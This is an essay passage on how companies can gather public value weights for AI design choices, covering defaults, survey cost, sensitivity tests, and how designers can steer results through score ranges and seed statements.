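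People seem to want this kind of control in moderation. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 79% wanted some influence over a chatbot's instructions, but only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. The most popular option was to set preferences without writing the instructions. One participant didn't want to act as a developer because they wouldn't feel confident about what the changes would do.

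The default still needs care, because many users will never change it. If the interval doesn't show which design is better, the default should probably be the design that is easier to undo. That is Y, because users who want more accuracy can turn storage on later, while a conversation that has leaked under X can't be taken back.

Other weights have to be the same for everyone. A food donation can go to only one recipient, and a hospital can't let each patient choose how much waiting time counts when it allocates kidneys. People can't correct such a weight for themselves, so it needs the full procedure, a way to appeal, and a firm renewal date. The same applies when one person's setting affects others, as with smart glasses that record passers-by.

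### The cost of asking properly

One objection is that no company will do all this. Setting a slider takes a few seconds, whereas the food charity's participants attended four sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, and eight of the 23 dropped out before the end.

But the sample can be small. If people's weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, a random sample of about 60 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 on either side of the average, as narrow as the interval that settled the choice above. At the $10 an hour that Lee and colleagues paid, paying 60 people for four and a half hours each would cost less than $3,000. Staff time, recruitment and the briefing would cost far more, and comparing the two halves would take more people. But a company that can train a large AI model could probably afford all of this.

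The sensitivity test can also come first. If X wins for any accuracy weight above 0.2, and a quick survey finds hardly anyone near that figure, the full procedure would probably waste money. The procedure is worth paying for when plausible weights fall on both sides of the crossover and the decision is hard to reverse.

### How a designer can steer the answer

The more serious objection is that whoever runs the procedure can influence the result, for example by changing the range. Suppose people give accuracy a weight of 0.6 whatever range they see. X wins by 0.72 to 0.64 when accuracy is scored from 80% to 90%. A designer who prefers Y could score accuracy from 80% to 100% instead, although no design gets near 100%. X would then score 0.5 on accuracy and Y 0.2, and Y would win by 0.52 to 0.42. If people adjusted fully to the wider range, their weight for accuracy would rise to 0.75 and X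 would still win, but the earlier experiments suggest that most wouldn't.

Huang and colleagues are unusually open about the choices they made. They supplied 21 statements to start the voting, excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and removed or rewrote some statements from the public. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because training on principles couldn't give the chatbot that ability. They also set the length of the public's list to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own list.

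They think the starting statements probably made no material difference, since 275 statements remained after moderation. This argument isn't fully convincing, because the first participants saw the starting statements before writing their own, and later participants saw what the first ones had written. Running the process twice with different starting statements would test whether they affected the results. In OpenAI's project, the company chose the prompts and decided which changes to adopt. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the criteria they supplied may have anchored people's answers.

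No procedure can remove this influence, since somebody has to write the questions, but a company can make it easier to detect. Outsiders could choose the ranges and write the briefing, and half the participants could see a different list of values. The company could also file the designs, their scores and the crossover with an independent body before it collects any weights, which would make it much harder to adjust the scores after seeing which design lost. Participants shouldn't see the crossover until they have answered, because someone who knows that design X needs a weight of 0.54 to win can exaggerate her own weight to help it.
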